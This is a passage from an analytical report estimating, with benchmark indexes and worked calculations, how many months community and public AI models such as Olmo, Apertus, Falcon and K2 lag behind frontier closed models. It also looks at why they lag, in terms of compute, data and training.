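# How Far Community and Public AI Models Lag the Frontier, and How Much They Are Used

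## How a capability gap is turned into months

An AI model's lag is the time between its release and the earlier date when a frontier model, one of the strongest then publicly available, first performed as well. If the lag is five months, the model's users get roughly what users of the best model could already get five months earlier. Researchers like to quote months because test scores have no natural unit, and most people understand a six-month delay more easily than 8 points on an index. However, converting a gap in scores into months involves several choices, which together can double the result.

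Nearly all published lags compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through the maker's own service. The open-weight models in these comparisons come from companies in China (Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) and the United States (Meta and Amazon). Community and public models, which come from volunteer communities, nonprofit institutes, universities or states, have different lags, but the lag of the best company-made open-weight model is a minimum for any of them that score below it. A lower score matches an older frontier model, so on the same scale and the same day the lower-scoring model must be at least as far behind. Researchers have to measure models such as the nonprofit Olmo, Switzerland's Apertus and Abu Dhabi's Falcon separately to find out how much further behind they are.

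### One scale from many tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for example a few hundred graduate-level science questions. No single benchmark can support a comparison over several years, because early models score near zero on a hard one and later models score near 100 percent on an easy one, so the scores no longer separate strong models from weak ones. Testers also rarely run every model on every benchmark. Psychologists had the same problem with exams and addressed it with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. An examiner can then compare two students who took different exams, provided that enough other students took both.

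The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) carries this idea over to AI. It comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the mathematics. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark should score 50 percent. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73 percent, and a model two units above it 88 percent. A steep slope belongs to a benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard, so that scores shoot up within a narrow band of capability. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks has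 a shallow one.

Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, so a program estimates them. It starts them all at default values and adjusts them to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty on extreme values. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, after dropping every model with results on fewer than four benchmarks. A complete grid of models and benchmarks would have had 6,802 scores, so about four in five were missing. The method still works because the models share enough benchmarks to be placed on a common scale.

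The fit does not determine the scale's zero point or unit. Predictions stay the same if the same amount is added to every capability and difficulty, or if the scale is stretched and the slopes are shrunk to match. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). Because the zero point is arbitrary, differences between scores are meaningful but ratios are not. GPT-5 scores 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it makes no sense to call it 15 percent better.

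Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number per model is a simplification. It predicts scores well where data are plentiful. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fit accounted for an average of 81% of the variation (R² = 0.81). The errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, while on GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

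Old scores also change, because Epoch AI refits the index as new results come in. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in July 2025, scored 134.8 in Epoch's October 2025 table and 140.6 in its May 2026 table. The score of OpenAI's closed model o3 rose by less, so the gap between the two shrank from 9.3 points to 6.7, although neither model had changed.

### Reading the lag off the record

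Line up the closed models by release date and keep only those that beat every earlier one. The result is a staircase, flat while a record stands and with a jump wherever a better model comes out. The lag then takes one subtraction:

lag = release date − first date on which a closed model scored at least as high

Kimi K2.6, a later Moonshot model, came out on 20 April 2026 and scores 151.6 in Epoch's May table. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0, slightly below Kimi K2.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025 and scores 153.45. If Gemini 3 Pro counts as the first closed model to score above 151.6, the lag is 153 days, or five months.

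That figure is uncertain because Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3. If the true score is at the low end, GPT-5 had already reached it, and the lag grows to 256 days, or over eight months. If it is at the high end, Kimi K2.6 would have outscored even GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released in March and which scored 157.7, and there would be hardly any lag.

But a range from zero to eight months overstates the uncertainty, because the errors in these scores are not independent. The scores are all estimated jointly, so a change in the benchmark data that raises Kimi K2.6's score will tend to raise its neighbours' scores too. The intervals for Kimi K2.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro also suggest this. Each extends about 3 points below the estimate and almost 8 above it, as one would expect if the top of the scale stretches and shrinks as a whole. One model's score would therefore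 seldom move to the end of its interval while the others stayed fixed.

Epoch deals with this by using a bootstrap. It draws benchmark scores at random from its collection, with repeats allowed, refits the whole index, and does this many times. In each redraw, it checks whether the open-weight model beats a given closed record-holder. If the open-weight model wins in at least 5 percent of the redraws, Epoch treats it as having plausibly caught up. This rule is lenient because the open-weight model only has to be not clearly worse than the closed one. Gemini 3 Pro's lead of less than 2 points over Kimi K2.6 may well be too small to count, in which case Epoch would start counting the lag only from the next closed model that is clearly better.

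The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Epoch repeats its comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using the best open-weight model available on each day, and averages the results. Others measure once, at release. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, because another 29 days had passed. "Release" can also mean either the launch of a model or the publication of its weights. Moonshot had launched the model on 24 October, as Maier (2026) noted in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and at first offered it only through its own apps and programming interface. Counting from the launch would cut the lag to 53 days.

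All these lags measure the age of the closed model that an open-weight model has matched, not how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) applies the subtraction above to a different composite of benchmarks, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and puts Z.ai's GLM-5.2 at 3.4 months behind in June 2026, when it was level with GPT-5.4 at 51 points. The best closed model that month, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. On the related index that Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 by 4 November at the latest, about five months after Fable 5's release.

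### Dividing the gap by the trend

A quicker conversion, which doesn't need the staircase, divides the gap in points between the best closed and best open-weight models on a given day by the number of points the frontier gains in a year. The best ECI score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. Epoch's average gap for January to May 2026 was 8 points, which converts to 0.53 to 0.57 years, or 6.4 to 6.9 months. Epoch's 90 percent confidence interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, which widens the range to 5.6 to 9.4 months.

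Yet Epoch's headline figure for the same five months is a lag of four months. Most of the difference comes from the 5 percent rule. Epoch reports that its average would grow to six months if the open-weight model's central estimate had to exceed that of the closed model it was catching up with. Under that stricter rule, the staircase and the trend line nearly agree. The remaining difference is expected because the trend line smooths out a frontier that moves in jumps. Epoch also compares the 8-point gap to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

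The four-month figure is the age of the newest frontier models that open-weight models did not clearly trail. The six-month figure is the age of the newest ones they had equalled, which is closer to what most people understand by a lag.

The trend method also has a weakness, because its result depends on the estimated rate of progress. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the top scores in Epoch's table rose by 9.35 points, or about 13 a year. At that pace, an 8-point gap equals more than seven months. Ho and colleagues estimated the yearly gain at 0.55 units on the original scale of their paper, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 0.67, so the pace is uncertain by about a fifth in either direction. A burst of progress at the frontier also makes a given gap in points equal fewer months, even if no open-weight model has improved.

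### The lag of company-made open-weight models

Epoch's estimate of the lag averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025, with a gap of about 7 points. The early 2026 average was slightly higher, at four months and 8 points, but this is weak evidence that the gap has widened because it covers only five months, while the earlier average covers almost three years. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) put the lag at about six months in February 2026 and described it as steady. Lambert also judged talk of open models catching up to be overblown, which carries some weight because Lambert is a prominent advocate of open models and works on the Olmo models at the nonprofit institute Ai2.

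Lags in single fields tend to be longer than Epoch's general averages. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cybersecurity version of the ECI and found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on that index, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, reports a lag of about seven months on a test from September in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Lyptus Research found a lag of about 5.7 months on offensive cyber tasks, in a study that The Decoder covered.

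The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on cyber skills since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI measured for models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill such as reverse engineering, on which GLM-5.2 performed like closed models from four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. On a 32-step range, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them and because a stalled run may reflect poor long-term planning as easily as poor hacking.

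The most recent general figures are Raschka's, which include the closed models of late 2026. They use the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, which is a lag of about three months. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier, a lag of about six months.

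Raschka's lags at release show no steady trend since 2024: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo. *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives a wider range, from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and its chart suggests that the gap has narrowed. The older points warrant some caution. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to measure all past models with a single set of benchmarks, because every benchmark is a product of its era. The index behind the 9.8 months consists of tests that are hard for 2026 models, so models from 2023 all score near the bottom, in an order that is partly noise. One small model, Solar Mini, scored above several stronger models of its time and had to be excluded by hand.

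### Public tests, private tests and weak skills

The choice of tests can matter more than the choice of formula. Two open-weight models from 2026 have been through enough different evaluations to show this. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates AI models, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) two months later.

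| Tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's own choice of benchmarks | about 2 months | 2 months or less (coding only) |
| Artificial Analysis index, in *How far behind is open-source AI?* | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| Narrow cyber tasks, AISI | 5 months | 4 months |
| Cyber ranges, AISI | over 7 months | almost 7 months |
| General capability, CAISI | about 8 months | about 6 months |

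CAISI's statistical method is similar to Epoch's but simpler. It uses single tasks instead of whole benchmarks and leaves out the slope, so a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ). CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which was eight months older. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, had more than ten times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 solves it more than 90% of the time.

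DeepSeek's own report placed DeepSeek V4 Pro beside Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both then about two months old. CAISI had committed to its nine benchmarks beforehand, so it could not pick only those on which the model did badly. Two of the nine were not public. On the public coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, V4 Pro solved 74 percent of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 81 percent. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, they scored 44 and 78 percent. GLM-5.2 showed the same pattern two months later, scoring 75 percent on the public test and 42 percent on the private one.

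The most likely explanation is that developers train toward public benchmarks, either by training on similar tasks or by failing to keep the questions out of the training data. PortBench may also be harder, and a harder test separates strong models that would score close together near the top of an easier one. But difficulty can't fully explain the difference between public and private tests, because it also appears across a wider set of benchmarks. Researchers measured how long open-weight models took to pass score thresholds that closed models had already passed on 17 benchmarks. The lag was four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones.

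The figure from private tests may be somewhat too high. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting firms, and a badly configured host lowers the score. Some closed developers also had partial access to some of the supposedly private tests, which would have let their models pass the thresholds early. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running the DeepSeek and Z.ai models itself, after first reproducing results their makers had published, and still found a lag of six to eight months. Epoch accepts that its four-month average is probably too low. If a reported lag of two or three months rests on public benchmarks alone, it is therefore reasonable to add a few months.

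Leading closed laboratories hold back some of their strongest systems for safety or commercial reasons, and a model without public scores cannot appear on the staircase. Published lags therefore also understate how far open-weight models are behind the best systems inside closed laboratories, by an unknown amount. Raschka gives the same caution about the December figures. The public frontier is still the right comparison for studying what people use, since almost nobody can use an unreleased model.

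Averages can also hide one very weak skill. Lambert criticizes composite indexes for this reason, and argued against averaging the test results when Ai2 presented its latest Olmo models. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on the index Raschka used, but The Decoder reported that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at writing cyber exploits. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weakness in this area was partly deliberate. According to Maier, Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before releasing the weights. For users who need that skill, the model is much further behind than the 64-day figure suggests, though the weakness doesn't affect other users.

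The same averaging can hide a strength. The benchmarks behind the ECI cover coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, general knowledge and writing. A model whose makers focused on something else, such as a language with few speakers, will have that strength barely reflected in its ECI score, so its lag in months will look longer.

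## How far behind community and public models are

Epoch AI keeps a running estimate of how far open-weight models in general lag the frontier, but there is no equivalent for community and public models. Estimates for them rely on scattered test scores, comparisons by the models' own makers and the judgement of people who work with them. Most fall between one and two years at release. By comparison, the company-made open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 was about seven and a half months behind when it came out in December 2025, measured by simply subtracting release dates.

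### Models without scores

Epoch's May 2026 table lists several community and public models without ECI scores, including OLMo 2 13B and Tülu 3 70B from the nonprofit institute Ai2. BLOOM, which the research collaboration BigScience released in 2022, and the early models of the volunteer group EleutherAI also have no scores. The public models with scores are old or specialised. They include four Falcon models from the Technology Innovation Institute, a state-funded laboratory in Abu Dhabi, and the newest of these dates from May 2024. Three sizes of StarCoder 2, a programming model from a collaboration that included Hugging Face, ServiceNow and Nvidia, also have scores.

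A blank probably means the model has results on too few benchmarks, since testers tend to focus on widely used models.

The other large composite, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, has a similar gap. Artificial Analysis' entries for Apertus 70B, the Swiss national model, and Olmo 3.1, a recent Ai2 model, show no scores on the index's fifth version, which appeared in October 2026. According to the entries, neither model has a public API, which is probably why. The gap matters because Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) notes that version 5 is the first to draw mostly on private tests. Company-made open-weight models lose ground on private tests, but it is unknown whether Olmo and Apertus do too.

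If a public model has no ECI score, but its makers report that it beat a model that has one, the date when closed models first reached the other model's score gives a rough estimate of the lag. This assumes that the makers' tests measure much the same thing as the index. Makers also choose which tests to report, so these estimates are more likely to be too short than too long.

### Olmo 2 32B

Ai2 released Olmo 2 32B on 13 March 2025 as a fully open model, with public weights, training data and code. Interconnects' announcement, *Gemma 3, OLMo 2 32B, and the growing potential of open-source AI*, compared it with the original GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. The lag on that comparison is 24 months.

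The same announcement reported that Olmo 2 32B beat GPT-4o mini, which gives a much shorter lag of about 13 months. This lag is counted from 15 February 2024, the date of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is the first closed model in Epoch's table with an ECI score at least as high as GPT-4o mini's (127.8 compared with 127.0). Counting from GPT-4o mini's own release in July 2024 would understate the lag, because it was a small, cheap model and the frontier had already passed its level.

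The two results are eleven months apart even though GPT-4, at 126.0, and GPT-4o mini differ by only one point, well within the error of either score. The results differ this much because, after GPT-4, Epoch's table has no higher-scoring closed model until February 2024. GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023, might have been one, but that version has no score. Its April 2024 successor scored 127.6. If the November version was already that good, the 13-month result would become 16 months.

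A third comparison in the announcement gives a minimum for the lag. Olmo 2 32B came close to Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen model but did not match it. If that was Qwen2.5-72B, which scores 129.4, closed models had passed its level in June 2024 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Olmo 2 32B was at least nine months behind.

Interconnects also estimated that fully open models in general were about 18 months behind closed ones, and that the gap had stayed fairly steady. The announcement shows no calculation, but the estimate comes from inside the team that built the model and falls near the middle of the range.

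### Olmo 3 and Apertus on an outside index

Artificial Analysis runs its own tests, so its scores don't depend on what the makers choose to show, but they do vary with the version of its index. LLMBase's *ai2 Models*, which copies figures from Artificial Analysis, gives Olmo 3.1 32B Think a score of 13.9. Opper's *Olmo 3.1 32B Think* gives the same model 7.1 and labels the figure as coming from a previous version. The scores differ only because the versions use different tests and weights, so a lag calculated from one version's Olmo score and another version's frontier score would be meaningless.

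Olmo 3.1's score of 13.9 most likely comes from the version of the Artificial Analysis index in use in April 2026, on which GPT-5.5 scored 60 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, over nine months before Olmo 3.1, and scored two and a half times as high, so Olmo 3.1 lags the frontier by more than nine months. DeepSeek's open-weight V3 model from March 2025 also scored higher than Olmo 3.1, at 22.

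A better estimate needs the date when a closed model first scored about 14, and the April scores don't reach back that far. The trend can fill in roughly. The frontier rose from 35 to 60 in the 14 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5.5, or about 1.8 points a month. Extending that line backwards gives

lag = months since Claude 3.7 Sonnet + (35 − score) / 1.8

Four public models have scores that appear to come from the same version. Design for Online's *AllenAI* gives the score for Olmo 3, and Artificial Analysis' *Olmo 3 32B Think* gives the model's release date. Design for Online's *OLMo 2 32B* and CloudPrice's *Apertus 70B Instruct* give two of the other scores.

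| Model | Release | Index score | Months since Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Lag from the trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 32B | March 2025 | 10.6 | 0.6 | about 14 months |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | September 2025 | 7.7 | 6 | about 21 months |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | November 2025 | 12.1 | 9 | about 22 months |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | December 2025 | 13.9 | 10 | about 21 months |

These figures could easily be wrong by several months. The line extends well below the lowest closed-model score it is based on, and the index uses hard tests, so weak models score close together at the bottom. The scores are also second-hand copies. Still, the result for Olmo 2 32B agrees with the 13-month lag from the GPT-4o mini comparison, which used different tests and a different index.

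According to the trend line, Olmo fell further behind during 2025. Its score rose by 3 points in nine months while the frontier gained about 16. Olmo 3 and 3.1 made large gains in mathematics, but the overall score rose little because the index also counts agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Both models score close to zero on that work.

The Swiss AI Initiative, a collaboration between the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, developed Apertus 1.0. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports an estimate by Federico Magnolfi, head of language processing at the Swiss firm Artificialy, that the model was around two years behind the best American models when it launched. This is one engineer's estimate, but Artificialy uses Apertus extensively and has little reason to understate its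 quality.

The order of the scores supports Magnolfi even without the trend line. Apertus 1.0 scored below Olmo 2 32B despite coming out almost six months later, so its lag was longer by at least that much. If Olmo 2 32B was 13 to 24 months behind, Apertus 1.0 was at least about 19 to 30 months behind.

Apertus 1.5 came out on 24 July 2026. The team trained the existing models further, using 2 trillion more tokens for the 70-billion-parameter version, and added image input and an optional reasoning mode. *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), by Public AI, which hosts the model internationally, promised benchmark results in a later technical report. Swissinfo reported that, in the team's own benchmarks, the original 70-billion-parameter model was well behind open-weight models of similar size, especially in programming, mathematics and reasoning.

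No source gives a lag in months for the new version. It would have been two years behind at release if it matched the frontier of July 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest ECI score. Version 1.0 came out almost eleven months before the update, so an update with no improvement would have been nearly three years behind. Both firms Swissinfo interviewed found real improvement, so the lag is probably shorter.

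### Other national models

Falcon-180B, from September 2023, is a rare case of a national model with its own ECI score, 111.1. GPT-4, released almost six months earlier, scored 126.0, so the lag was at least that long. It was probably longer, because GPT-4 is the oldest closed model with a score in Epoch's table. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, from November 2022, has no score, but a related model, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored 112.9. If text-davinci-003 was already as good as Falcon-180B, the lag was more than nine months.

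Falcon-180B was roughly level with Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had come out seven weeks earlier and scored 113.1. So in 2023 a state-funded laboratory could still keep close to a leading American maker of open-weight models. The laboratory's next scored model, the much smaller Falcon 2 11B, scored 109.1 in May 2024, which puts it at least 14 months behind the frontier. Meta's Llama 3 70B had reached 122.7 the month before.

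The strongest recent work in the United Arab Emirates comes from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), whose Institute of Foundation Models released K2-V2 in December 2025. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that this fully open model beats Qwen2.5-72B and approaches Qwen3-235B. Both Qwen models have ECI scores, which give a lower and an upper limit for K2-V2. Closed models passed Qwen2.5-72B's score of 129.4 in June 2024 and the first Qwen3-235B's score of 139.7 in December 2024. K2-V2 was therefore between 11 and 18 months behind, if the university's comparisons also hold on other tests.

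In September 2026 MBZUAI (2026) launched K2 Horizon, six fully open models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, and claimed top-tier performance in every size class. Artificial Analysis gives the largest, K2 Horizon 375B, 31 points on its index, against a median of 18 for comparable models. That is a good result for a public model, but converting it into a lag in months would require the scores of older closed models on the same version of the index. On the April 2026 scale, 31 points would place the model below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more than 18 months behind, but this probably overstates the lag because Artificial Analysis has since replaced several tests.

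The EU-funded EuroLLM project has a 22-billion-parameter model focused on European languages. *Technical reports* compares it with Apertus and Olmo on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. EuroLLM 22B scores 69.8. In the EuroLLM team's tests, Apertus 70B scored 67.9 and Olmo 3.1 scored 80.1. Their own makers report 65.2 and 86.4, so changing the test set-up moves a score by 3 to 6 points. EuroLLM's 2-point lead over Apertus is smaller than that and means little, but Olmo's 10-point lead over EuroLLM is probably real.

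The EuroLLM team's results include Olmo 3.1, so they date from December 2025 or later. Ranking below Olmo 3.1 would put EuroLLM 22B roughly 21 months or more behind, but one exam that mostly tests knowledge is weak evidence about a model whose makers cared most about languages.

### Models that start from someone else's

All the lags above belong to models whose makers trained them from scratch. Many other community and public models are derivatives, which means that their makers took a released model and trained it further. A derivative begins with the capability of its base, so its lag says little about what its makers could do alone. Roughly,

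lag of derivative = lag of base at its release + time since then − what the extra training gains

Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, was three months behind the frontier when Alibaba released it in September 2024. If a university published a lightly adapted version a year later, that model would be about 15 months behind. The university would have used a tiny fraction of Alibaba's computing power, yet its model's lag would be shorter than that of Apertus.

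Tables of public models can include models built on a company's base model. Epoch lists Ai2 and the University of Washington as the makers of Tülu 3 70B, but they trained it on top of Meta's Llama 3.1. MBZUAI (2026) announced in January that K2 Think V2, a reasoning model it released with the companies G42 and Cerebras, had moved to the university's own base model, K2-V2, and was the first version to be open from end to end. A score for an earlier K2 Think is therefore not evidence of what the university can train from scratch.

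Developers can also build on public models. AI Singapore, which runs the national SEA-LION project, adapted Apertus and several other models to Southeast Asian languages. Because these models had quite different starting points, a single lag figure for "Singapore's model" would make no sense.

### At equal size

When a model with 32 billion parameters is compared with the frontier, it is being compared with closed models that are probably far larger. That is the right comparison for someone choosing between chat services, but a hospital or public office that wants to run a model on its own hardware needs to know how it compares with other models that fit on the same machine.

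On that measure, Olmo 2 32B beat Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B, which was six months older, and Mistral's 24-billion-parameter Small model. Google had released a model of nearly the same size, Gemma 3 27B, one day before Olmo. According to Interconnects, the two were very similar after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, but Gemma was far ahead after the later stages, which teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. Closed models had first passed Gemma's ECI score of 131.1 six months earlier, so Google's model was about six months behind the frontier, compared with 13 to 24 months for the nonprofit's Olmo.

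The 70-billion-parameter K2-V2 took longer to overtake its nearest equivalent, Qwen2.5-72B, which Alibaba had released more than 14 months earlier.

By the summer of 2026, small size had also become a weaker explanation for poor performance. Willison (2026) noted in August that Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point below GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters. K2 Horizon's 32-billion-parameter model came out a few weeks later, and its makers compared it with that Qwen model in *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF*. The last column below divides Qwen's odds of success by K2 Horizon's, where the odds are the share of tasks solved divided by the share failed. This corrects for the fact that two models scoring near 100 percent can't be many points apart.

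| Test | K2 Horizon 32B | Qwen 3.8 27B | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (multi-step work in a computer terminal) | 36.6% | 79.8% | 6.8 |
| tau3-Banking (using tools to serve bank customers) | 22.5% | 48.0% | 3.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 82.3% | 90.5% | 2.0 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 30.2% | 44.7% | 1.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 22.8% | 33.9% | 1.7 |

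Qwen leads on every test, which is hard to reconcile with the university's claim of top-tier performance in every size class. But K2 Horizon beats IBM's Granite 4.2 30B on four of these five tests, and it is level with another company model, Muse Glimmer 30B, on science questions. The version compared is labeled "Stage1", so later training may improve it.

The comparison also implies that K2 Horizon 32B lags by at least six months. GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.4 in June 2026, Qwen 3.8 27B is slightly below GLM-5.2, and K2 Horizon is clearly below Qwen. K2 Horizon therefore trails GPT-5.4, which came out six months before it. The real lag is probably much longer, because the agentic gap is so large.

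### Large gaps and small ones

Agentic work is the weakest area in every set of results that covers it. Olmo 3.1 solved none of the tasks in Terminal-Bench Hard, according to LLMBase. In April 2026 the three leading open-weight models solved 43 to 46 percent of them and GPT-5.5 solved 61 percent. Design for Online lists Olmo 3's scores as 1.5 for agentic work and 73.7 for mathematics. Artificialy, which otherwise praises Apertus 1.5, found its agentic abilities weaker than those of other open-weight models. These models mostly can't book travel or repair a software project, so describing them as two years behind is not useful to someone who wants an AI system for such tasks.

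Programming scores depend on the kind of task tested. LabIndex's *OLMo 3* reports that Olmo 3 scored 91.4 on HumanEvalPlus, where models write short, self-contained functions. Its score on Artificial Analysis's coding index is only 10.5, because that index includes longer tasks in realistic settings. Apertus 1.0 scores 1.9 on the coding index, while GPT-5.5 reached 59.1 the following spring, according to LLMBase's *Model Comparison*.

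Public models vary widely in mathematics, and at least one does well on problems with a single checkable answer. In an outside test, Olmo 3.1 solved 77 percent of the problems from AIME 2025, a competition for strong secondary-school students, which confirmed Ai2's own figure of 78 percent. Apertus 1.0 had no reasoning mode, and mathematics was among its weakest subjects. Olmo 3.1 did much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, scoring 6 percent against 44 percent for GPT-5.5 four months later.

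Public models come closest to the frontier in translation and smaller languages, and the evidence for this comes mostly from practical use. Artificialy told Swissinfo that it often prefers Apertus to other models for clients' translations, especially among Switzerland's four national languages. Apertus's training data covers more than 1,800 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German dialects.

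This evidence is limited because the firm's tests are internal, with no published scores for Apertus and a current frontier model on the same texts. The firm also prefers Apertus for sensitive documents, where data protection matters as well as quality. Apertus seems good enough at Swiss translation to be chosen on merit, but the evidence doesn't show that it is better than the best closed models.

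A model can be good with languages and still give unreliable answers in them. The Zurich agency Liip tried Apertus in a search tool that answers residents' questions about the city. Liip found version 1.5 more useful than its predecessor and more likely to respond that it lacked information. But the model still trailed commercial ones on Liip's most important criterion, whether the sources support every part of an answer. Liip had not used it in any client project.

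The table below lists the estimates. "Minimum" means the true lag is at least that long, and the confidence rating applies to the figure as stated.

| Model | Release | Lag behind closed models at release | Method | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 6 months (minimum) | Its own ECI score | High |
| Falcon 2 11B | May 2024 | 14 months (minimum) | Its own ECI score | High |
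| Olmo 2 32B | March 2025 | 13 to 24 months | Makers' comparisons with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 | Medium |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | September 2025 | 21 to 24 months | Trend line and an engineer's estimate | Medium |
| K2-V2 | December 2025 | 11 to 18 months | Makers' comparisons with two Qwen models | Low to medium |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | December 2025 | about 21 months; 9 months (minimum) | Trend line; comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Low; medium to high for the minimum |
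| EuroLLM 22B | December 2025 or later | about 21 months or more | Order on one exam | Low |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | July 2026 | unknown, probably under three years | Time since version 1.0 | Low |
| K2 Horizon 32B | September 2026 | 6 months (minimum) | Makers' comparison with Qwen 3.8 27B | Medium |
| K2 Horizon 375B | September 2026 | unknown | No matching scores for older closed models | None |

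## Why they are behind: computing power, data and training methods

Apertus 1.0 is the most useful case for studying why public models lag. It was roughly two years behind the frontier when it came out, and its makers published its data, methods and many of the problems they ran into. The usual explanations for the lag are too little computing power, stricter rules about data, and too little of the later training that teaches a model to reason and act.

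### The size of the training run

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, in FLOP. A common rule estimates it from the model's size and the amount of text:

C = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments a model reads. For each token, predicting it takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more, for a total of six. Apertus has 70 billion parameters and read 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations (FLOP). The model's technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), gives a more detailed estimate of 6.74 × 10^24.

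Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 10 times as much compute to train as Apertus, and xAI's Grok 4 about 80 times as much. It labels both estimates speculative. Firmer estimates can also be imprecise. Epoch AI estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, based on Anthropic's comments that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with Apertus | ECI score | Epoch's confidence in the compute figure |
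|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 79 times | 147.4 | Speculative |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 10 times | 150.0 | Speculative |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | September 2025 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1 | none | (from the formula) |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 0.9 times | 148.2 | Likely |
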